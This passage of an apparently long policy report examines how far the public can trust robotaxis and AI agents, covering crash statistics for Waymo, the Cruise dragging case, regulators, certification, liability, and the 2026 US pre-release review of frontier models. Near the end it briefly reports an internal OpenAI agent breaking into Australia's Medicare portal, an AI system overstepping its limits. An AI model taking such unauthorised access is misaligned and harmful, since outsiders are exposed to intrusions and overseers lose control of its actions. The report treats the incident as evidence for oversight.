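After n miles with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of a record this clean. (This is different from a 95% chance that the cars are safe, which also depends on what we had reason to believe about them beforehand.)

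The US road death rate was 1.34 per 100 million miles in both 2020 and 2022. To show that it was no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death, a distance over which human drivers would cause three deaths on average. The required distance grows as roads get safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the latest rate at 1.10, which raises the distance to about 272 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about twelve and a half years.

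That shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show that they were four times as safe, as many of the Koreans and Chinese in the earlier survey wanted, a fleet would need almost 900 million miles without a death. Any real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if such a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance.

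*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 5 billion figure, since a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and it doesn't affect the 3/n rule, which doesn't use the normal distribution. But the objection matters when analysing a real fleet with one or two fatal crashes.

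Road records can show how a fleet compares with human drivers on injuries years before they can do so for deaths. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### One death, an update or a new city

A single fatal crash doesn't prove that a fleet is dangerous, but it makes safety much harder to prove. The same reasoning gives a higher limit for each fatal crash:

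| Fatal crashes in n miles | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.34 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 224 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 354 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 470 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 579 million |

(It is better to count fatal crashes than deaths here, because one crash can kill several people and the calculation treats each event as independent.)

After a software update, it is unclear how much a fleet's earlier miles still count as evidence of its safety. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, receives new software, and drives another 10 million, also without a death. If all the miles count, the upper limit on its death rate is 1.4 per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. If only the new miles count, the limit is 30, about 22 times the human rate. The right figure is usually between the two, since most of the software carries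 over, but statistics alone can't determine it. For example, nothing in Waymo's earlier miles indicated that its August 2025 release would be faulty.

A company also cannot collect enough miles on each software release. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four longest-served areas in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need over a year to drive 224 million miles without changing the software.

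Insurers face the same problem when they set a price. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a potential change in risk and asks how much experience in one city should count in another. Software trained mostly in Phoenix, for example, may do worse at first at San Francisco's denser intersections. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang estimated that a city's own record should get between 12% and 46% of the weight in its risk estimate. The rest, more than half even for established cities, had to come from the average elsewhere. The data included crashes of all kinds, which are far more frequent than deaths.

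The human benchmark also changes when a fleet enters a new city. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. In Minnesota the rate is 0.62, so a fleet would need about 480 million death-free miles there to show that it matches the state's drivers. Minneapolis also has long, icy winters, and Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall. These differences give some support to the council members who wanted to keep a person in the driver's seat.

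### Deploying before the proof exists

These distances put numbers on the chicken-or-egg dilemma, since only deployment can produce the miles that would justify it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose a way out of this circle. They would let a company deploy when it has good reason to expect acceptable safety, even though the uncertainty is still large, provided it does four things:

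- It tests the cars as far as is practicable, through analysis, simulation and road driving.
- It follows rigorous engineering practice, including established standards for conventional software. It should not, for instance, train a machine-learning system on the same data it will use to check the system's safety.
- It monitors the cars in service, investigates near misses as well as crashes, and fixes what it finds.
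- It has a strong and transparent safety culture, so that people inside the company act on bad news.

Simulation and road tests aren't enough because they can miss rare hazards. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles, bases the simulation on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks it with 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road tests. The simulation can hardly include a hazard that nobody knows about. If there are 50 such hazards, a deployed fleet will run into one of them every 2 million miles on average.

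Field feedback works through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for robotaxis near schools might claim that children at bus stops face no unreasonable risk. To support this, the company would have to show that a car recognises a stopped school bus, stays stopped, and gets correct answers from remote staff when it sends a request for help. Each claim needs evidence, such as track tests, and an indicator that could prove it wrong once the cars are in service. For the second claim, the indicator might be how often a car moves off too early per thousand stopped buses. If that number rises, part of the argument has failed, and the company should act before a car hits a child.

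The danger is that a company releases a poor system and promises to fix it later. Koopman and Wagner expressly reject this and say no developer should wait for several fatal crashes before acting. But their approach still depends on a promise about future conduct, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Waymo says it tests every software release against set criteria and has a safety case that includes the results. Its public safety page describes this process but not the full argument, so residents who read it must take the conclusion largely on trust.

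People on the street bear much of the risk while a new fleet's safety is still uncertain. Suppose the fleet is, unknown to anyone, twice as deadly as human drivers. Over 224 million miles it would kill about six people, where human drivers would have killed three. If the company relied only on deaths to discover the problem, about as many people would die whether 100 cars drove those miles in ten years or 1,000 cars drove them in one. A small fleet is safer only if engineers use the extra time to study near misses and stop the fleet early.

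Koopman and Wagner don't discuss whether the people at risk have agreed to that risk. Passengers have, in the limited sense that they booked a ride. San Francisco's pedestrians were represented by a city that objected and a state commission that approved the service anyway. People in Minneapolis learned from the news that testing was about to start. At most, some people in these two cities consented through officials they had elected for other reasons. A company that asks people to live with uncertainty should at least tell them beforehand which indicators it will watch and what result would make it take the cars off the road. That would fall well short of individual consent, but it would give a city something specific to accept or refuse.

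### The road record

The most useful independent study of the record is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

The main difficulty was that the two groups report crashes differently. A federal order then required companies to report almost any contact, even if the damage was very minor, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that injure someone. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of the automated cars' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a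 yes. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, across several companies, met this test.

Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be from 60% to 75%. The human rate covers all drivers in the same urban areas, including drunk and distracted ones, but excludes freeways, which the driverless cars didn't use at the time. The human crash data came from state databases, and the human mileage came from the Federal Highway Administration. Waymo supplied its own mileage, and the companies wrote the crash reports.

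Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too little data to conclude much from.

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. The company compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance.

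| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human benchmark | All drivers in the same urban areas | Drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Crashes involving pedestrians | 1 crash, too few to judge | 93% fewer with injuries |
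| Crashes involving cyclists | 3 crashes, too few to judge | 86% fewer with injuries |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | No separate comparison | 95% fewer |

For bystanders, the pedestrian and cyclist figures matter most. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but with only three crashes, the true figure could have been far lower or several times higher. Over the longer distance, Waymo had fewer injury crashes than expected, by a margin that chance can't plausibly explain. It counted nine with cyclists, where it would have expected 65 from human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, where it would have expected 93.

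Waymo's percentages depend on its choice of benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment is reasonable, and the overall reduction would still be about three-quarters without it. The choice of benchmark matters more in San Francisco, where Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the rate in the IIHS study was 1.27. The IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the busy parts of the city where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only about 47% below the IIHS figure. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the driving its cars do, but the gap between the benchmarks is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than the exact number.

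Insurance claims are a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Jang's paper on pricing cites research with the insurer Swiss Re that found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo in 25.3 million miles. Per mile, that was 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers had. The gap was almost as large when Waymo was compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in the research, so the check is only partly independent.

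It is still unclear whether Waymo reduces deaths. Its 95% reduction means it recorded about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had 58. Waymo doesn't count the fatal ones separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. If none of the three was fatal, the upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes over 271 million miles is 1.1 per 100 million miles, no lower than the national death rate in 2025. But the national rate includes freeways. On ordinary streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's upper limit would be below that rate if it had one fatal crash, but not if it had two.

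*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes an August 2026 crash in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. Crash rates of this kind include crashes regardless of fault, so a few such events could decide whether Waymo's record looks better or worse than human drivers' record.

### What the crash files can hide

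*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) shows how easily the federal crash files can mislead. Jang used an AI model to sort the descriptions of 2,450 crashes by type and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes.

Most companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The IIHS researchers found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that were serious enough to report, but could not say whether that was many or few. Jang instead compared the types of crash that automated cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle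 in front. This kind of comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash too often.

The companies also write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the separately recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the AI model identified only seven of these from the text, even though Jang had told it to ignore fault. For crashes in which an airbag went off, nearly 18% of the descriptions didn't mention the airbag or anything else that would have made the crash worth reporting to the police.

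The IIHS study also relied on the companies' descriptions, although it checked the airbag records separately. Its conclusion is still robust. The study excluded 308 crashes of driverless Waymo cars as too minor, and across all companies, 16% of the excluded crashes had some police involvement. If we add back the same share of Waymo's, about 49 crashes, Waymo's crash rate is still 44% below the human rate. The difference would disappear only if about 139 of the 308 had been wrongly excluded.

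Counting tows biases the comparison in the opposite direction, against automated cars. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but companies also tow automated cars that are barely damaged and can't resume driving. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained. An opponent of robotaxis could use the first method to produce an alarming but false statistic.

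Finally, about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, which made injuries less likely. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang examined, compared with 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

Teoh and colleagues point out that an empty car may still benefit society, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. On their injury figures, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose, which seems unlikely. But having no one in the car does not protect pedestrians. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag went off are also 82% less frequent. This is a good answer, and together with the figures for pedestrians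 and cyclists it suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the overall reduction.

### Failures without a crash

When a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the mile still counts as safe in a crash record. Waymo's cars kept doing this in Austin after the December 2025 recall. According to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*, the violations continued despite several attempts at a fix. The NTSB lists one that happened two days after the incident in which a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer, and it involved a bus on a route for children with special needs.

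These are the near misses that Koopman and Wagner want companies to learn from, and they show that field feedback is useful but limited. Waymo identified a cause and changed the software within months, but much of the evidence came from outside the company.

The nineteen violations in Austin are also only a count. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely a system is used and how often each use causes harm. They treat vehicle crash filings as an example of the strongest type of evidence, direct measurement from an authoritative source. They also note that usage figures for most AI systems either don't exist or aren't public, so an AI agent's record can't yet support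 even the simple 3/n calculation.

The harm from blocking emergency crews is even harder to count. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, a patient may die of a heart attack, and no crash database will record it. San Francisco's firefighters had been complaining about such delays since at least 2023. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that many of Waymo's cars blocked the city's streets during a mass power outage in December 2025, and that the company suspended service. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report of another suspension in Atlanta, where the cars had failed to handle flooding. Averages capture such events poorly because the whole fleet can fail at once, possibly when a city most needs clear roads.

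Even when a crash is counted, the crash rate may not show whether the car was driving carefully enough beforehand. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries and, according to NTSB, didn't need to go to hospital by ambulance, so the statistics record one minor injury. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo used a computer model to estimate that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. If the model is right, the car may have reacted well once the child appeared. But a careful driver might have been passing the school more slowly, and the comparison doesn't test that because it starts from the same situation.

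### Which claims hold up

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on the city streets where they have driven most | Well supported |
| They injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists per mile there | Well supported, though mainly by Waymo's own analysis |
| They are involved in fewer fatal crashes | Plausible but unproven |
| They are safer than a careful and competent driver | Plausible but unproven |
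| They will do as well on freeways, in snow or in a new city | Largely untested in public data |
| They behave reliably around school buses and emergency crews | Not supported |
| Other companies' robotaxis are safer than human drivers | Impossible to judge without their mileage |

The first claim is well supported because police-reported crashes, airbag deployments and insurance claims all support it, and the known errors are too small to explain the difference from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than that of humans doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

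Because there are no crash statistics for careful drivers as a group, Waymo compares its cars with them in simulation, using a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. An 82% reduction makes it quite likely that the cars would do well against real careful drivers. It doesn't excuse driving past a stopped school bus, which a careful driver wouldn't do.

Almost all of the favourable evidence also depends on one company's openness. Teoh and colleagues could study Waymo because it publishes its mileage, but no national rule requires it to. Waymo could stop publishing if its safety record got worse, which is when the public would most need the figures.

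## Regulators, certifiers and liability as grounds for trust

A government could make Waymo publish its mileage, send engineers to check the figures, and take its cars off the road if the figures were false. People who cannot examine an autonomous system themselves therefore need to know whether someone with those powers is overseeing it.

### The case for trusting institutions

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public can only sensibly trust AI by trusting the institutions that control it. They have in mind AI in general, including software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Their argument goes roughly like this:

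1. Most people do not choose AI. They are subject to it, often without knowing, so they cannot punish a bad system by refusing to buy it.
2. They lack the expertise to judge even one system, and nobody has time to judge all the systems that affect one person.
3. In other areas of life, people solve this problem by trusting an institution. A patient trusts a stranger in a white coat because medicine has rules and penalties.
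4. An institution earns this kind of trust only if it has clear rules and people with the power to enforce them, and if the public can see that they punish breaches.
5. AI has few such rules and little enforcement.
6. So it is reasonable for the public to distrust AI until governments supply them.

Knowles and Richards use "institution" to mean the whole arrangement of rules and enforcers, not a single company or agency. They want companies to document how they built and tested a system, in a standard form that outside auditors can inspect. The auditors' decisions would gradually form something like case law. Knowles and Richards think explaining to the public how a program works could even reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check the program themselves. They also warn that companies could use documentation merely to whitewash their systems.

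The first two steps describe a pedestrian's position well, but the conclusion is a little too strong because people can have other good evidence. A Phoenix resident who has read the insurers' study of Waymo has reason to believe that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, even though the researchers cannot punish anyone. But even that study depended on crash reports that a federal order forced companies to file.

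A bigger difficulty is that people can trust an institution that doesn't deserve it. Knowles and Richards claim that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy, but this works only if the public can tell a good regulator from a bad one. Their examples of conduct that builds trust include displaying certificates and announcing the removal of harmful systems. They insist that the auditing behind a certificate must be genuine, but most people see only the certificate. If warranted trust must fall when a regulator gets worse, much public trust in regulators is probably unwarranted. For example, a state could cut its robotaxi inspectors from twenty to two without most residents hearing about it.

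Visible enforcement can also make better-regulated systems seem more dangerous. Suppose robotaxis in each of two states develop ten serious faults in a year. One state's regulator finds and announces eight, while the other's finds and announces two. Residents of the better-regulated state will read about four times as many failures and may well conclude that their robotaxis are more dangerous.

*Fiduciary Responsibility* (Harper and Weber, 2023) draws on a sociological theory that people accept a risky technology if they think that it benefits the public and that the institutions in charge are competent and act with integrity. Because the theory concerns what people think, it can help predict acceptance but cannot show that an institution deserves it. Harper and Weber's main example is the Los Angeles police, who used software to predict crime and, they argue, failed in their duty to the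 public. When a public body runs the system, another body, such as a court or an independent auditor, has to check it.

### What regulators must do and what people can see

| Task | What it takes | What a member of the public can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports | A legal duty to report by a deadline, with penalties for omissions | Published reports, but not the incidents or details that a company left out |
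| Inspect evidence independently | Power to demand original video and data, and staff who can interpret them | That an investigation is open and, perhaps much later, its findings |
| Suspend permission | Power to act quickly, and conditions for letting the company return | The order, and whether the cars disappear from the streets |
| Assign liability | A rule about who pays when there is no driver to blame | Statutes and court judgments, but rarely the terms of a settlement |
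| Give the injured an answer and a remedy | Somebody who must explain what happened and pay for the harm | Very little, unless a court or the injured person makes it public |

Suspension is the easiest of these to observe, and independent inspection is among the hardest. The other four depend on inspection, because a regulator can't suspend a company over something it doesn't know about.

### Cruise in San Francisco

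On the evening of 2 October 2023, less than two months after California let Cruise charge for rides at any hour, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. A Nissan had hit the woman as she crossed against a red light and thrown her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car stopped after hitting her, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, Fortune (2024) reported, and the car pulled over with her underneath.

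The most detailed account of the next three weeks is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. They had a 45-second video of the whole event for officials, and planned to let it "speak for itself" and discuss the dragging only if somebody asked.

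| Agency | Its power over Cruise | What it learned from Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | None over the permits | On 3 October, they watched the full video several times, and Cruise confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath |
| California's DMV | Could suspend its driverless permits | On 3 October, a video that the DMV says ended at the first stop. Several Cruise employees recalled playing all of it, over a poor connection. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
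| NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator | Could investigate defects and seek penalties | On 3 October, a call in which the dragging did not play, then a copy of the full video. Written reports on 3 and 11 October left the dragging out |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Could suspend its passenger permit and fine it | On 3 October, a phone call that left the dragging out. The full video came on 19 October, the deadline the commission had set |

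The city officials therefore got the clearest account, although they had the least power to respond. Some Cruise staff had hesitated to show them the video because they saw the transport agency as an adversary. A highway patrol official who had attended the DMV briefing later told Cruise that the officials there felt "punked".

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It gave two reasons: the cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether they were safe. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country. In November it recalled the software that, according to NHTSA, could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

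The fines came later and were small. The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days the company withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly for two years on mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise had also found four other crash reports that lacked necessary details. That November, it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for giving NHTSA a false record. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

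The three penalties total about $2.1 million. No regulator had ordered the robotaxi service to close, but in December 2024 Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding it, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

### Whether oversight worked

Once the DMV acted, oversight was effective. A single order took every driverless Cruise car off California's roads, and anybody in San Francisco could see they were gone. NHTSA later explained that it had discovered the omission by watching video it had requested, and the recall dealt with the fault itself. This is close to what Knowles and Richards ask for, because the regulators had rules and enforced them in public.

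Regulators did much worse at detecting the problem. Although a federal agency had the full video from the first day, Cruise's driverless cars kept running for 22 days after the crash, with software that could have done the same thing to someone else. The DMV relied on another agency to inform it. The commission had also received earlier warnings. After its vote in August, San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, complained that the commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars had interfered with the city's streets, and had not investigated them.

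The commission also never conducted its own full investigation of the crash. San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but the commission relied on the law firm's report, according to SFist (2024). The judge in charge reasoned that a settlement would let staff oversee Cruise rather than fight a long legal dispute. That is understandable for an agency with few staff, but the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Smith (2024), a specialist in the law of driverless cars, pointed out that the report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover General Motors'.

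The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The two accounts can perhaps be reconciled, since companies sometimes accept a charge to end a case. But the lawyers' report, which Cruise paid for, gave a much milder account than the charge did.

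On balance, San Francisco residents were right to trust the state to stop a company it had caught, but they could not rely on it to notice a danger promptly and were lucky that several agencies were involved. A cheap improvement would be to require companies to send the original recording of any serious crash to every responsible agency within a day. What the agencies learned would then not depend on the quality of an internet connection or on what the company chose to mention.

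### An answer and a remedy for the injured

Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist, nearly four times the three penalties combined. ABC7 News' *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident* (2024) also mentions a settlement, but attributes it to a report. The public could not easily tell whether she received a fair remedy.

If her claim had gone to court, the court would have had the difficult task of working out which injuries came from the Nissan, which from the Cruise car's first impact and which from the dragging. A settlement avoids that question, which may suit the injured person, but it leaves no judgment to guide later cases. Knowles and Richards want the public to be able to sue partly because court decisions help establish what counts as acceptable.

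People with less serious injuries may get no compensation. Suppose a robotaxi breaks a cyclist's wrist. To show that the software was defective, the cyclist may need data that only the company has and an expert who charges more than the claim is worth. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes compensation easier to get for victims of the self-driving cars it covers. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Such a rule also gives insurers a financial reason to find out which cars are dangerous.

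Money is only part of a remedy, because people also want to know what happened and why. Researchers call a system answerable if someone responsible for it must give the people affected a proper account and respond to their concerns. Hatherall (2023) describes a British project on answerability in which researchers interviewed professionals in health, finance and government. They then held four focus groups of eight people, one for each of these fields and one for members of the public.

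The researchers found that answers helped people see a system as trustworthy in some contexts but not others. People often wanted to know why the system had made a particular decision, what would happen in future, and how an organisation's values had shaped the system. Members of the public and professionals disagreed about what counted as harm. It was unclear what British regulators expected of organisations. The groups had too few participants to show how common these views are, and they did not discuss robotaxis.

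Their questions still apply to the Cruise case. Cruise answered the one about the future in its recall, where it said what it would change. The question about values is harder, because companies seldom volunteer unflattering answers. San Franciscans got one only because the law firm's report included employees' messages, and the commission's judge had ordered Cruise to attach that report to its settlement proposal. That order took almost no effort and was probably the commission's most useful contribution.

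### Certification and who pays for it

Fines and lawsuits come after somebody has been hurt, whereas a certifier could examine a system beforehand and keep checking it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (July 2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues propose independent certification for AI. They argue that buyers cannot tell a careful company from one that only describes itself as careful, so companies earn nothing extra by being careful. In a survey they cite of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% thought that companies with better practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

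Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, laws and standards and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose a scheme with several levels. The lowest would use evidence that many responsible companies already collect, such as safety tests and incident records, and higher levels would require evidence of good results in real use. They take the idea of levels from LEED, an American rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. They also model the scheme on SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customers' data, which became almost compulsory because large customers insisted on it.

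This model protects customers better than bystanders. A business can refuse to buy uncertified software, but pedestrians cannot choose to encounter only certified cars. A certificate would protect pedestrians only if a government required it for a permit or if insurers charged uncertified companies more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want regulators and insurers to use the certificates. They also expect the law to set a minimum standard, so a robotaxi's benefits to blind passengers should not excuse endangering cyclists.

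They say that certifiers must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and they warn that the industry could capture certifiers. Their remedies include disclosing conflicts, independent oversight and checking whether different certifiers reach similar conclusions. But they do not say who would pay the certifiers. If each company chooses and pays its own, a strict certifier will lose business to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage investments chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that graded them, and the agencies gave top grades to many investments that later collapsed.

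An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of the factories in the study. For those factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

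A state could do the same with robotaxis by charging every company a fee and choosing the certifier itself. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess a self-driving car, and some of those will hope to sell the companies other services. Repeating a robotaxi safety assessment might also take months, whereas an inspector can repeat a pollution reading in an afternoon. Even so, there is little reason to let a company choose its own certifier.

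### Rules in force in December 2026

| Place | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and self-driving companies must report certain crashes | In force |
| California | Police can issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law | In force since July 2026 |
| Connecticut | A pilot scheme for independent organisations to check AI systems against the state's objectives | Signed into law in June 2026 |
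| Germany | A vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries it causes, even if nobody was at fault | In force |
| European Union | Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products, now expressly including software | New rules cover products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Great Britain | A company takes legal responsibility for how its authorised self-driving cars drive | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

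California's rule fills a gap in traffic enforcement. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no driver. Under the rule, a notice now creates an official record of such a violation, which the DMV can use when it reviews a company's permit.

The European directive could do more for injured people. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, a court can presume that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect that seems likely but would be excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. These presumptions would help the cyclist with the broken wrist. But the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault.

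The EU's AI Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk AI systems after release and report serious incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, some until August 2028. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, because cars have their own approval rules.

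Under the new liability directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and loss of personal data. A government could not claim under it if an AI agent broke into its website.

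## Who decides on the release of AI agents

California requires a company to get a permit before it releases a robotaxi, but no American law requires one for an AI agent, so the company decides for itself. Since June 2026 the federal government has asked to see the most capable models before release, under rules it has not published. An agent can also harm people outside the company before anyone decides to release it. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one.

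### From training to release

In the United States, an agent reaches the public roughly like this:

| Stage | Who decides | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal tests | The company | None, although an agent with internet access can already affect outsiders |
| Federal preview of the most capable models | Federal officials, if the company takes part | None, and the rules are secret |
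| Decision to release | The company, by its own standards | None |
| Use | Customers | People can decline to use the agent, complain, sue or lobby politicians |

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June, told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officially, companies take part voluntarily. According to Just Security, the order expressly creates no licensing scheme, and the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new law from Congress.

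That month's events made the scheme look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The withdrawal gave rival companies a strong reason to volunteer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. It apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and officials had no formal tests or agreed thresholds to apply. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and the Center for American Progress'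 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as licensing in practice.

On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public knows about it mainly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art", and excludes open models, which anyone can download. For a bystander these priorities are backwards, because nobody can recall the copies of an open model, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly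 on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, such as the Medicare breach.

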